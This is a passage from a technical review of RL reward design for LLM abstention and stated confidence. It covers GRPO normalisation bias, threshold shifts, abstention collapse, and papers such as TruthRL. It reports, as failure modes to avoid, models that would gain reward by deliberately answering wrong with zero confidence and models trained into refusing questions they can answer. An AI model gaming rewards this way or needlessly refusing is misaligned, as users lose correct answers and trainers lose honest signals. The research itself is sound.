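Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to events with more than two outcomes. They prove that mean-centring preserves the direction of the honest update. They also prove that, in large groups, the division preserves the target only if the scores have the same spread for every outcome. Otherwise the division may sharpen the forecast, flatten it or move probability from one outcome to another. The first row of the table shows flattening, since a model that states 0.3 is pulled towards 0.50 rather than 0.7.

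They then trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search the news and forecast events from a prediction market. Here the Brier score is a loss summed over all the outcomes, so lower is better. With the Brier score as the reward, the loss was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. With the logarithmic score as the reward, the Brier loss was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

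The first pair is weaker evidence than the second because 121 of 3,188 forecasts were malformed with the division, compared with 3 without it, and malformed forecasts got the worst possible score. If that score was 2, the maximum loss, the malformed forecasts account for about half of the gap. The two runs in the second pair had only 10 and 13 malformed forecasts, and training with the division still left the loss higher than the untrained model's 0.731. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both runs, removing the division still gave significantly better scores.

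### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model that states confidence in its own answers is in a different position, because each sampled answer is right or wrong separately. The best-known reward for this is RLCR, which Damani and others introduced in 2025. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (c − z)².

The first term rewards a right answer, and the second is the Brier score for the stated confidence. For any success rate q, the model maximizes its expected reward by honestly stating c = q. That expected reward is q², so it increases with the success rate.

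*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that the logarithmic score is risky here because a model could avoid the confidence penalty by deliberately answering wrong and stating a confidence near zero. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest attempt with a success rate of q = 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberate error with zero confidence earns 0. The deliberate error has the higher expected reward at any success rate below about 0.65. Forecasting does not have this problem because the forecaster does not control the event.

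In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards causes trouble when the answers are all right or all wrong. Suppose the success rate is 0.7 and the trainer samples eight answers, seven with a stated confidence of 0.70 and one with 0.75. If all eight are right, their rewards differ only slightly, but the division enlarges that difference and gives the answer with 0.75 an advantage 3.02 higher than the others. If six are right and two are wrong, most of the spread in rewards comes from the difference between right and wrong, so a right answer with 0.75 gets an advantage only 0.05 higher than a right answer with 0.70.

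About 6% of such groups are entirely correct, and fewer than one in 10,000 are entirely wrong. The entirely correct groups raise confidence so strongly that the other groups, which would keep it accurate, cannot offset them. The same fault, giving too much weight to groups without errors, lowered the learned threshold for abstaining.

Larger groups help on questions of middling difficulty. With 32 samples at q = 0.7, only about one group in 90,000 contains only correct answers. But at q = 0.95, 19% of groups of 32 still do, and if the model cannot distinguish these questions from harder ones, its confidence rises on both. Larger groups also don't help if the model gives the same answer every time, because its samples are then either all right or all wrong.

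### What recent confidence training does

Several teams have dropped the division. Ye et al. note that Turtel et al. and Chandak et al. had already done so when training forecasters in 2025. He et al. did the same for abstention thresholds. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes GRPO with the division as the typical way to train stated confidence.

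*EmoCaliber* (2025) trains a model to recognise emotions in images. With the Brier score and standard GRPO, most of the model's stated confidences rose above 0.9. Removing the division and switching to a logarithmic reward fixed this problem. The paper made both changes at once, so the result does not show which one mattered, though the calculation for proper scores suggests it was the division.

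In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to state, at each step of a household task in a text-based game, the probability that it would eventually succeed. The training formula subtracts the group's average reward from each reward but does not divide the result by the group's standard deviation. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without harming the agent's success rate.

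The same study compared RLOO with GRPO on recorded shopping tasks. The AUROC was 0.80 and 0.88 in two runs with RLOO, and 0.61 and 0.68 with GRPO. This is weaker evidence for RLOO than it appears, because the reward depended mainly on the order of the stated confidences and was not a proper score. If GRPO also omitted division by the standard deviation in these runs, the two methods differed only by a constant factor of 7/8, which could hardly explain the gap.

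*TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence without using an answer key. It rewards the model for stating a confidence close to the share of its samples that give the same answer. If this target is computed from the group, each answer changes the targets of the others, which could bring back the problem described in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. *TTCL* avoids this by taking the shares from earlier rounds of training and by applying the advantage for confidence only to the tokens that state the confidence, which don't affect the other samples' targets.

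The earlier shares also slow a feedback loop in which the model settles on one wrong answer and becomes certain of it. However, they are not an outside check, so a wrong answer that dominated at the start still receives a high target. Zhang and colleagues also found that calibration may not carry over to new subjects. A model trained with RLCR on mathematics was well calibrated on another mathematics test but had a calibration error of 0.73 on a set of factual questions. Their method reduced this to 0.29, which is still large.

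Removing the division does not help if the model always states nearly the same confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with an RLCR-style reward and 32 samples per question. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The runs were only lightly tuned. A likely reason, given in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, is that reinforcement learning can learn only from the confidence values that the model samples. If the model never states 0.6, training cannot make that value more likely, just as it cannot make abstention more likely if the model never abstains.

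Some methods therefore train the stated probability directly. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reached a calibration error of 0.031 with supervised training from the same starting model. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the sampled number with a confidence value that ordinary gradient descent can adjust.

In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. Their model writes an assessment of its answer, and the trainer computes the confidence from the probabilities of two designated tokens. GRPO, with the division, trains the written assessment. A separate loss, equivalent to the logarithmic score, adjusts the confidence without comparing it with other samples. They report better calibration, so keeping the division need not ruin calibration if another part of the training adjusts the confidence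 directly. They did not test how much the division worsens calibration.

### When the division does little harm

The bias causes little error when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. A model that states a probability of 0.99 is off by 0.02 if the true probability is 0.97, but by 0.29 if it is 0.7. A calibration test made up mostly of very easy and very hard questions could therefore miss the problem.

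The bias also depends on the constant that training programs add to the standard deviation. This constant is usually tiny. Ye and colleagues used 0.000001, whereas the standard deviations in the group of four were 0.057 and 0.168. If a trainer made the constant much larger than the typical standard deviation, the divisor would hardly depend on the outcome and the bias would almost disappear. This would be nearly equivalent to removing the division and lowering the learning rate.

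## Following the balance between answering and abstaining during training

With mean-centring, the learned threshold for a single question equals the intended one as long as the success rate stays fixed, but a correct threshold at the start of training does not determine the final balance between answering and abstaining. Practice raises the success rate during a real run, so a question on which the model should abstain at the first step may be worth answering a hundred steps later. The model also uses the same parameters for all questions, so an update that makes abstention more likely on one question usually makes it more likely on others.

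### How hard questions can silence easy ones

Che and colleagues simulated a model with a success rate of 0.9 on half of its questions and 0.2 on the other half. The model has only a noisy internal signal of which kind each question is. With a penalty of 4.5, answering earns 0.45 points on average on the first kind and loses 3.4 on the second. If the signal is strong, the best policy is to answer about 47% of the questions. But the model starts by answering 88% of them, and answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question. Training therefore weakens the model's general tendency to answer, which lowers the answer rate on both kinds. By the end of the simulation, the model was more likely to abstain than to answer on every question.

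This collapse occurs only if answering everything loses points on average, the model itself chooses whether to abstain during training, and the questions share an internal signal with a limited range. Che and colleagues prove that if each question had its own adjustable answer rate, training would reach nearly the right decision on each one. The limited range matters because the model has to magnify differences in the signal before it can answer one kind of question and abstain on the other. This takes time, and the updates shrink in the meantime.

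### Why the pull towards the original model fades

One might expect the common penalty for drifting away from the starting model to stop the collapse. Let a be the answer rate. As calculated earlier, the reward's push on the log-odds of answering is proportional to a(1 − a) times the average gain from answering. The drift penalty pulls the log-odds back in proportion to

a(1 − a) × β × (distance of the log-odds from their starting value),

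where β is the weight of the drift penalty. Both contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. The pull back fades as fast as the push that it is supposed to resist.

In the simulation, β was 0.001. A fall in the answer rate from 88% to 0.1% moves the log-odds by about 8.9, so the pull is then 0.0089 times the common factor. The average push towards abstaining was 1.475 times that factor at the start. If the push stayed at that level, the pull would be 0.6% as strong at that point, and the two would balance only after the log-odds had moved by 1,475.

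An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its choices varied, fades in the same way. Standard training does not measure the drift in the opposite direction, although this would work better because the penalty would then grow without limit as the answer rate approaches zero.

### A reward curve that looks healthy

When answers are rare, the log-odds of answering fall at a speed proportional to the answer rate, so the decline slows as answers become rarer. The answer rate then roughly halves each time the number of training steps doubles. The average reward is negative and shrinks in magnitude in the same way, rising towards zero, the reward for abstaining. Someone watching only the reward would see steady improvement.

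The speed depends on the advantage formula. When the advantage is divided by the standard deviation and a typical group contains several answers, the push is proportional to the square root of the answer rate, and doubling the number of steps cuts the loss to about a quarter. Once most groups contain at most one answer, the slower pattern returns, along with the effective penalty of 1. In tests on a four-parameter component, the push was proportional to the answer rate raised to the power 0.51 with the division and 0.95 without it, close to the predicted 0.5 and 1.

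Dynamic sampling does not help if it discards only unanimous groups. The collapse takes fewer training steps, but each step uses more samples, and Che and colleagues prove that the average push per sampled reply is unchanged.

### Collapse in real models

To test this in a full language model, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with a penalty of 4.5. They used RLOO, which omits the division, so the division could not cause the result. On 80% of the training questions, the model was right between 15% and 35% of the time. On the other 20%, it was right at least 90% of the time. The model had to start each response with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the experimenters could measure the answer rate exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

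On 500 easy questions held out of training, the median answer rate fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. The model could still answer them correctly; when the experimenters forced it to reply, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout. In a paired control, they removed only the reward updates that came from the hard questions, and the median answer rate stayed at 1.000, so those updates had made the model stop answering the easy questions. At the end of the collapsed runs, the updates from the reward and from the drift penalty were both essentially zero.

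By a rough calculation, little of this would appear in the average reward. With success rates of 0.25 and 0.95, answering everything scores about −2.4 per question, refusing everything scores 0, and answering only the easy questions scores about +0.15. A model that starts by answering everything and ends up refusing every question still achieves 94% of the possible improvement.

The 7B version of the model also collapsed within ten steps, although it had started by answering only about half of the questions it could answer. Its answer rate stayed near one in ten thousand for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered somewhere between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median on easy questions returned to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still refused many of them. This single run suggests that the collapse can end by itself, though later than many trainers would wait.

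Both models come from one family, the experimenters chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and forcing a choice at the first token is unusual. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same failure without that forced choice. They gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value in between for a safe fallback. With a fallback reward of 0.4, RLOO trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to abstain on every mathematics problem in its training set. In a maze task with a small neural network, both GRPO and RLOO reached 100% fallback within a few steps, and entropy bonuses did not improve performance. RLOO learned anything useful in the maze only when the fallback reward was below the network's current success rate. This is another form of the first of the three conditions, and Zeng and colleagues' Llama runs that ended in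 universal abstention also fit it.

Over-abstention can be brief, however. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with Dr. GRPO. With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 but was back to 10% by step 300, while abstention on the harder puzzles stayed above 95%, which is close to what the trainer would want. The model may have recovered quickly because it was still learning to solve the puzzles, whereas the simulation by Che and colleagues held the success rates fixed. With penalties from 1 to 5, the model abstained selectively, and with a penalty of 20 it ended up abstaining on everything.

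### Answering everything and abstaining afterwards

The repair that Che and colleagues propose removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αz + 1 − (c − z)².

After training, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). The average gradient on the reported confidence is 2(q − c), which does not depend on the answer rate. The model also answers every question during training, so every question keeps providing evidence about whether the model was right.

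The weight α has to be above 1. With α = 0, a model with a success rate of 0.4 earns 0.76 on average if it reports its confidence honestly, but it could earn 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence. RLCR corresponds to α = 1, apart from a constant, and its incentive to improve vanishes on questions the model always gets wrong. With α above 1, the incentive to raise the success rate never vanishes, even on those questions.

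In simulation, the problem returned when training ignored errors in confidence below the threshold, where the system withholds its answers anyway. The learned confidence fell to just under the threshold and stopped, at 0.7499 for a threshold of 0.75.

On the same mixture of questions, the repaired training raised the share of easy questions that the 1.5B model answered from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of the confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run, a 7B model answered 98% of the easy questions by the end of training. For both models, a small trained component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so these runs do not show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

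Arora and colleagues keep abstention in training and change the objective instead. If abstention earns t, their method, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − t) × log(probability of a right answer) + t × log(probability of not being wrong).

The first term falls without limit as right answers disappear, so the push to recover does not fade in the same way. On mathematics, GracefulRL got more questions right at a given error rate than an RLCR-trained model with its low-confidence answers discarded. Mohamadi and colleagues also report that a model trained with an error penalty beat an RLCR-style model whenever errors counted against the score. Neither comparison used a correctness weight above 1 or a separate component for confidence, so neither tests the repair itself. But both are evidence against the idea that abstention must always stay out of training.

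GracefulRL has its own drawback, since it doesn't fully discourage guessing. For a question with a fixed success rate q below t, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives an answer rate of (1 − t)/(1 − q), whereas the ordinary reward would be highest at zero. At t = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the model would still guess 40% of the time. The reported results also suggest that some guessing remains. On the AIME competition problems, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lost only 3.1 points of success, but about a third of the answers it still gave were wrong, even though t was 0.8.

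### Checked pay and random pay

Bottman and Oblomkov studied what happens when the success rate changes. In their logic problems, a model can attempt an answer of "underivable" with supporting work, which is checked, or claim "derivable", which is not. They write p for the success rate of attempts, r for the reward for an attempt that passes the check, and b for the reward for the unchecked claim. The average reward is pr for an attempt and b for the unchecked claim, so with mean-centring the comparison is between pr/b and 1.

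If pr/b is slightly below 1, training makes attempts rarer. It may also make them better, and if p rises far enough while the model still makes attempts, pr/b rises above 1 and attempts become more common again. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. To test it, they compared the checker with a lottery that gave r at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. The two rewards had the same average at the start, but under the lottery, better attempts did not raise the average reward.

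When pr/b started at 0.95, the share of honest verdicts on problems where the goal did not follow fell to between 6% and 48% in all four checked runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. By then, their success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b to 1.06 or 1.07. All four lottery runs ended with 1% or fewer honest verdicts on these problems. Across nine matched pairs that started with pr/b below 1, five checked runs survived, two were undecided and two collapsed, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

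A model could also raise its success rate by attempting only the problems it finds easy. This accounts for about 1 point of a 12-point rise in the checked runs at 0.95, and improvement accounts for the other 11. Runs can avoid collapse only if they start near the threshold, since every run that started at 0.80 or below collapsed.

### The early dip and the ceiling

Runs that start slightly above 1 can also fall at first, because of updates from other questions. In the code-judging task described earlier, "correct" is the unchecked claim and a proven "buggy" is the attempt. On correct programs, only "correct" earns a reward, so training makes that verdict more likely, including on buggy programs. This effect fades once the model consistently calls the correct programs "correct", because their groups are then unanimous. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate from their measurements that pr/b would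 have to be about 2.1 for honest verdicts on buggy programs to rise from the first step.

The next table follows a three-billion-parameter coding model, with one run at each ratio. Before training, the model correctly classified 66% of the buggy programs and 80% of the correct ones.

| Starting pr/b | Buggy called buggy, step 10 | Step 40 | Step 100 | Correct called correct, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
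| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 51% | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 87% | 99% | 93% | 45% |

At step 40, the runs at 0.95 and 1.25 looked the same, but only one of them recovered. When the experimenters repeated the run at 1.25 with only the buggy programs, the dip disappeared and the model called 92% of them buggy at step 10. But by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy, because nothing in training discouraged that verdict.

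In the last row, the reward for the honest verdict is so high that the model also reports bugs in correct programs. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate, also from measurements before training, that the ratio can reach about 2.2 before this happens, and a second code model behaved similarly at ratios of 2 and 3. Because an immediate rise requires a ratio of 2.1, a trainer has hardly any room to avoid both the dip and the false bug reports on this task.

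### Paying generously, then cutting

A model that has already improved, and has settled on the other questions, should tolerate a lower ratio. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a large reward for checked attempts and reducing it once the current success rate is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 with the smaller reward.

One run on the easier logic problems trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, after which the reward was cut to the level that had given a ratio of 0.95 for the starting model. The share of honest verdicts stayed between 89% and 99%, and did not drop sharply as it had in runs that began at that reward. On harder problems, training first rewarded only answers with valid supporting work, which raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. Three runs then continued at the lower reward and ended with 78% to 82% honest verdicts, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs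 that had started at that reward.

The check is also useful in the generous phase. After a generous phase under the lottery, the success rate had not improved, and the model dipped to 29% before recovering to 83%. Each schedule started from only one generously trained model, so each schedule's reliability is uncertain.

### When the unchecked claim is "I don't know"

With an abstention reward, the unchecked claim is "I don't know", because it earns the same amount whether or not the model could have answered. Adding λ to every reward gives b = λ and r = 1 + λ, so pr/b is below 1 exactly when p is below λ/(1 + λ), which is also when answering everything loses points on average. The failure here is needless abstention, in which the model claims not to know things it does know.

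Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on school arithmetic with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At the start, the model got 70% of its answers right and abstained on 2% of problems.

| Penalty λ | Intended threshold | Abstention after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | At least 99% (two runs) |

At a penalty of 2.9, the model's accuracy passed 0.75 within 40 steps, so answering became worthwhile before the model had stopped answering. At 9.4, accuracy reached only 0.80 and 0.77, and the models abstained even on every problem they had solved in all eight attempts before training.

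None of these runs produced the selective abstention the reward was meant to encourage. With the two smaller penalties, the models still answered most of the problems whose success rate had been below the threshold. With a penalty of 2.9, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight, and on 1% of the rest. Whether the model answered everything or nothing depended mostly on its overall success rate, at least over 100 steps.

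For abstention, the schedule would start with a low penalty and raise it as accuracy improves. Bottman and Oblomkov did not try this. It could keep the model trying questions it is able to learn, but a low penalty also rewards more guesses, and the model may stop sampling abstentions before the penalty rises. Arora and colleagues tried a related method that kept the fallback reward at a fixed multiple of the current success rate, and found that the model could stop abstaining during training.

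### What to log

Mohamadi and colleagues recorded right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and malformed replies separately for easy and hard puzzles, so they could see that the model temporarily answered fewer of the easy ones. A trainer can sort questions into easy and hard by sampling the starting model several times on each. The same samples give the starting success rate, which the trainer can compare with λ/(1 + λ).

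| What to log | Warning pattern | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward and answer rate | The reward rises towards the reward for abstaining while the answer rate falls | The model is learning to refuse everything |
| Abstention on easy and on hard questions | Both rise together | Updates from hard questions are spreading to easy ones |
| Accuracy on fixed easy questions when the model must answer | Accuracy stays high while voluntary answers disappear | The model is refusing questions it can still answer |
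| Current success rate compared with λ/(1 + λ) | It is still below the threshold as answers become rare | Answers will probably disappear before they become worthwhile |
| Share of groups in which every reply abstains | It approaches 100% | Too little signal remains for a quick recovery |
| Answer rate on hard questions | It stays near 100% despite the penalty | The model is still guessing |
| Accuracy where the reply that training encourages is wrong | It falls as that reply becomes more common | The reward for that reply is too high |

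The fourth row helps distinguish a temporary dip in answering from a lasting collapse. If the current success rate is above the threshold and the model still answers fairly often, answering should recover. The trainer should measure the success rate on a fixed set of questions, because accuracy on the questions the model chooses to answer also rises when it abstains on the hard ones.

The share of groups in which every reply is an abstention falls as group size increases. At an answer rate of 0.1%, this share is 99.2% for groups of eight and 77.4% for groups of 256. A partial recovery may not show up in the median answer rate, as in the 7B run, so the log should also include the mean.

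These measurements have to start early. The models that Che and colleagues trained stopped answering within ten steps, so evaluating them every hundred steps would have detected this too late. With a checkpoint from before the models stopped answering, the trainer can restart with a lower penalty instead of waiting thousands of steps for a recovery that may not come.

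## Choosing the reward and testing the trained model

A trainer should fix the penalty first, because it sets the threshold that every later choice should preserve. A threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t). Teams often write the same reward as 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a for an abstention. The intended threshold is then (1 + a)/2, so abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

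A high threshold makes sense where a false answer does users far more harm than no answer. But a model whose success rate is still below the threshold may stop answering before it can improve.

### A penalty of 1: TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with standard GRPO, including the division, on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. They also trained both models with a right-or-wrong reward, which gave −1 for abstentions as well as wrong answers. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over CRAG and three other question sets. "Documents" means the model also received retrieved texts.

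| Model and setting | Right-or-wrong reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Llama, documents | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, no documents | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen, documents | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

Both runs in each row used the same advantage formula, so the difference comes from the reward. TruthRL gave somewhat fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. For Llama with documents, it gave 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, so it is the better model if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 of the credit for a right one. In the other settings, the break-even penalty is between 0.13 and 0.29.

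TruthRL's abstentions were also mostly appropriate. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards gave false answers to nearly all of them. The result held with three language models as graders. On GSM8K, a school arithmetic test very unlike the training questions, TruthRL reduced Llama's wrong answers from 16.3% to 12.7% and slightly raised its accuracy.

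It worked less well on MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. The score, right answers minus wrong ones, was negative in all four settings, so the models would have done better by abstaining on every question. Without documents, Llama answered about a quarter of these questions and got only a third of its answers right, although the intended threshold for answering was one half.

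Wei and colleagues also tried other abstention rewards, with Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Abstention reward | Intended threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that 0 is the best choice, but they scored all three models with abstention worth 0, which favours the model trained that way. If an abstention is worth 0.5, the third model scores highest, at 51.6 against 49.2 and 38.5. Compared with the second model, it had 6.1 points fewer right answers and 3.6 points fewer wrong ones. This implies a success rate of roughly 63% on the questions it stopped answering, so abstaining on them makes sense at a threshold of 75% but not at 50%. The trainer should score a model with the penalty that matters to users, even if the comparison papers use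 a different one.

TruthRL uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the only value for which dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves the threshold for answering a single question unchanged. But the division still gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Suppose a model cannot tell its questions apart, and its success rate is 0.95 on a quarter of them and 0.3 on the rest. It is right 46% of the time overall, so it should abstain, but in very large groups the division makes training favour answering.

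### Other abstention rewards on MedMCQA and MATH

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the abstention reward for two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They used standard GRPO with groups of eight on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, and added "I don't know" as an option. The cells again give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

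| Abstention reward | Intended threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

Jha and colleagues describe Granite as highly sensitive to the reward and Qwen as more robust. The models' starting accuracies may explain much of this difference. Without the option to abstain, Granite answered 47% of the questions correctly and Qwen 68%. Granite's accuracy was below the intended threshold in the last two rows, so answering every question would score worse than abstaining, and in those rows it mostly abstained. Qwen's accuracy was above the threshold in every row. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

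On the open-ended MATH problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention. GRPO with an abstention reward of −0.25 raised Granite's accuracy to 66%, and the trained model never abstained.

So that GRPO would have some abstentions to reinforce, Jha and colleagues first trained the model on examples in which 30% of the target answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know". After GRPO with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They point out that this halves the untrained model's errors and lowers accuracy by about 10 points. The result is much worse when compared with the model trained by GRPO alone, with 31 points fewer right answers and only 8 points fewer wrong ones. The random labels taught the model to say "I don't know" but not which problems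 to say it on, and it was right on only 57% of the problems it answered, compared with 66% for the model trained by GRPO alone.

They also tried labelling only the questions that Granite had got wrong. After this stage, Granite abstained about 60% of the time, and GRPO did not correct this. They suggest that a smaller share of abstentions, perhaps 10% to 30%, would work better.

### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

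The main argument for dividing is stability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that very large advantages make updates too aggressive and tiny ones make them vanish. The textbook therefore presents normalisation as a useful practical trick, even though normalising changes the direction of the gradient.

The division also puts different rewards on a comparable scale. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct format. Over five runs, 76% of replies had the right format with the division and none did without it, while tool-calling accuracy was almost the same (30.2% and 29.3%). A trainer who removes the division should therefore check that each smaller reward still has an effect, and raise its weight if necessary. *GDPO* instead normalises each reward separately within the group. This helped with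 format, but applying it to a reward with a penalty for errors would bring back the shifted threshold.

The choice of normalization seems to matter little for accuracy alone. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all. All three performed similarly, and the researchers chose the batch version as marginally better. *Magistral* (2025) also reports no significant difference between the three options.

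Neither comparison measured abstention or calibration. They also provide little evidence about rewards with a penalty, because most of the problem doesn't appear with right-or-wrong rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that in groups of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, the divisor varies by a factor of at most 1.51. With abstention and a penalty of 4.5, it can vary by a factor of 8.3.

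The division also does more harm when rewards are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) used scores from a reward model and found that removing the division improved both quality and variety.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps most of the stability without favouring particular groups. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that this leaves the best policy unchanged, because every answer is divided by the same number. Each answer does affect the batch's standard deviation, but the effect is small in a batch of several hundred answers.

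The trainer should still subtract each question's average first. REINFORCE++, as *Part I* (2025) defines it, subtracts the batch's average instead. One benefit is that a group of identical wrong answers then gets a nonzero advantage, but the advantages mostly reflect how hard each question is. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) found that training with REINFORCE++ had almost no effect, and that subtracting the group's average without dividing worked best.

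| What to subtract | What to divide by | Effect on the intended threshold | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | Group standard deviation | Moves it towards one half, unless the penalty is 1 | Extra weight on very easy and very hard questions |
| Group average | Nothing | Keeps it | Update size depends on the scale of the reward |
| Group average | Batch standard deviation | Nearly keeps it in large batches | Amplifies noise if the whole batch scores alike |
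| Batch average | Batch standard deviation | Nearly keeps it in large batches | Noise from differences in difficulty |

The drawback in the third row appeared in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), which used PPO. As the model mastered its training questions, the remaining advantages shrank, and dividing them by their small spread inflated them again. Removing the normalisation improved results on new problems. The second and third rows are the sensible choices for a trainer who cares about abstention, and the third is more convenient when the penalty is large.

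### Group size and ranks

Without the division by the group's standard deviation, group size does not affect the threshold. For a fixed total number of replies, it also has little effect on the average push on the answer rate, which is proportional to (G − 1)/G. Khatri and colleagues used 48 questions with 16 replies each. Using 96 questions with 8 replies each would reduce the average push by about 7% and double the number of questions in each update. If abstentions are too rare to learn from, raising the starting abstention rate therefore helps much more than enlarging the group.

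A trainer who keeps the division should avoid small groups, but even large groups do not correct the threshold when only one response gives an answer and the rest abstain.

Ranks suit tasks scored by a reward model, for which Choi and colleagues designed GOPO.

When the model can abstain, ranking answers by reward discards the size of the penalty for wrong answers. Right answers rank above abstentions and wrong answers rank below them, so abstentions get an average advantage of zero exactly when right and wrong answers are equally common. The learned confidence threshold for answering is therefore one half for any positive penalty and any group size, assuming that ties are broken at random. Ties also cause a problem, because GOPO's formula gives one answer +2 and another −2 even if all eight earned the same reward. When a program can check the answers, ranking has little benefit to offset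 these faults.

### Rewarding abstention or a stated confidence

Rewarding abstention trains the behaviour that users will see, but it fixes one confidence threshold for every user and depends on the model sometimes abstaining during training. Alternatively, the model can be trained to answer every question and state its confidence, so the threshold can be chosen later. The always-answer repair by Che and colleagues works this way, as does *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, which lets the user specify the threshold. Someone then has to apply the threshold, and the reward must not let the model gain reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

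Tan and colleagues worked out which confidence rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require that honesty about c pays best, and that the honest reward rises with the success rate, so that the model gains by answering as well as it can. They prove that, apart from constants, every such reward has the form

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt,

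where w(t) is never negative. This is the abstention reward again, added up over all thresholds. A model that states a confidence of c is in effect answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above it, and w(t) determines how much each threshold counts. RLCR, the reward for correctness minus a Brier penalty, has w(t) = 2(1 − t), so it gives high thresholds little weight.

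The three models have between about two and four billion parameters, and all were trained without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA-Modified, a set of questions with some of the source texts removed at random.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
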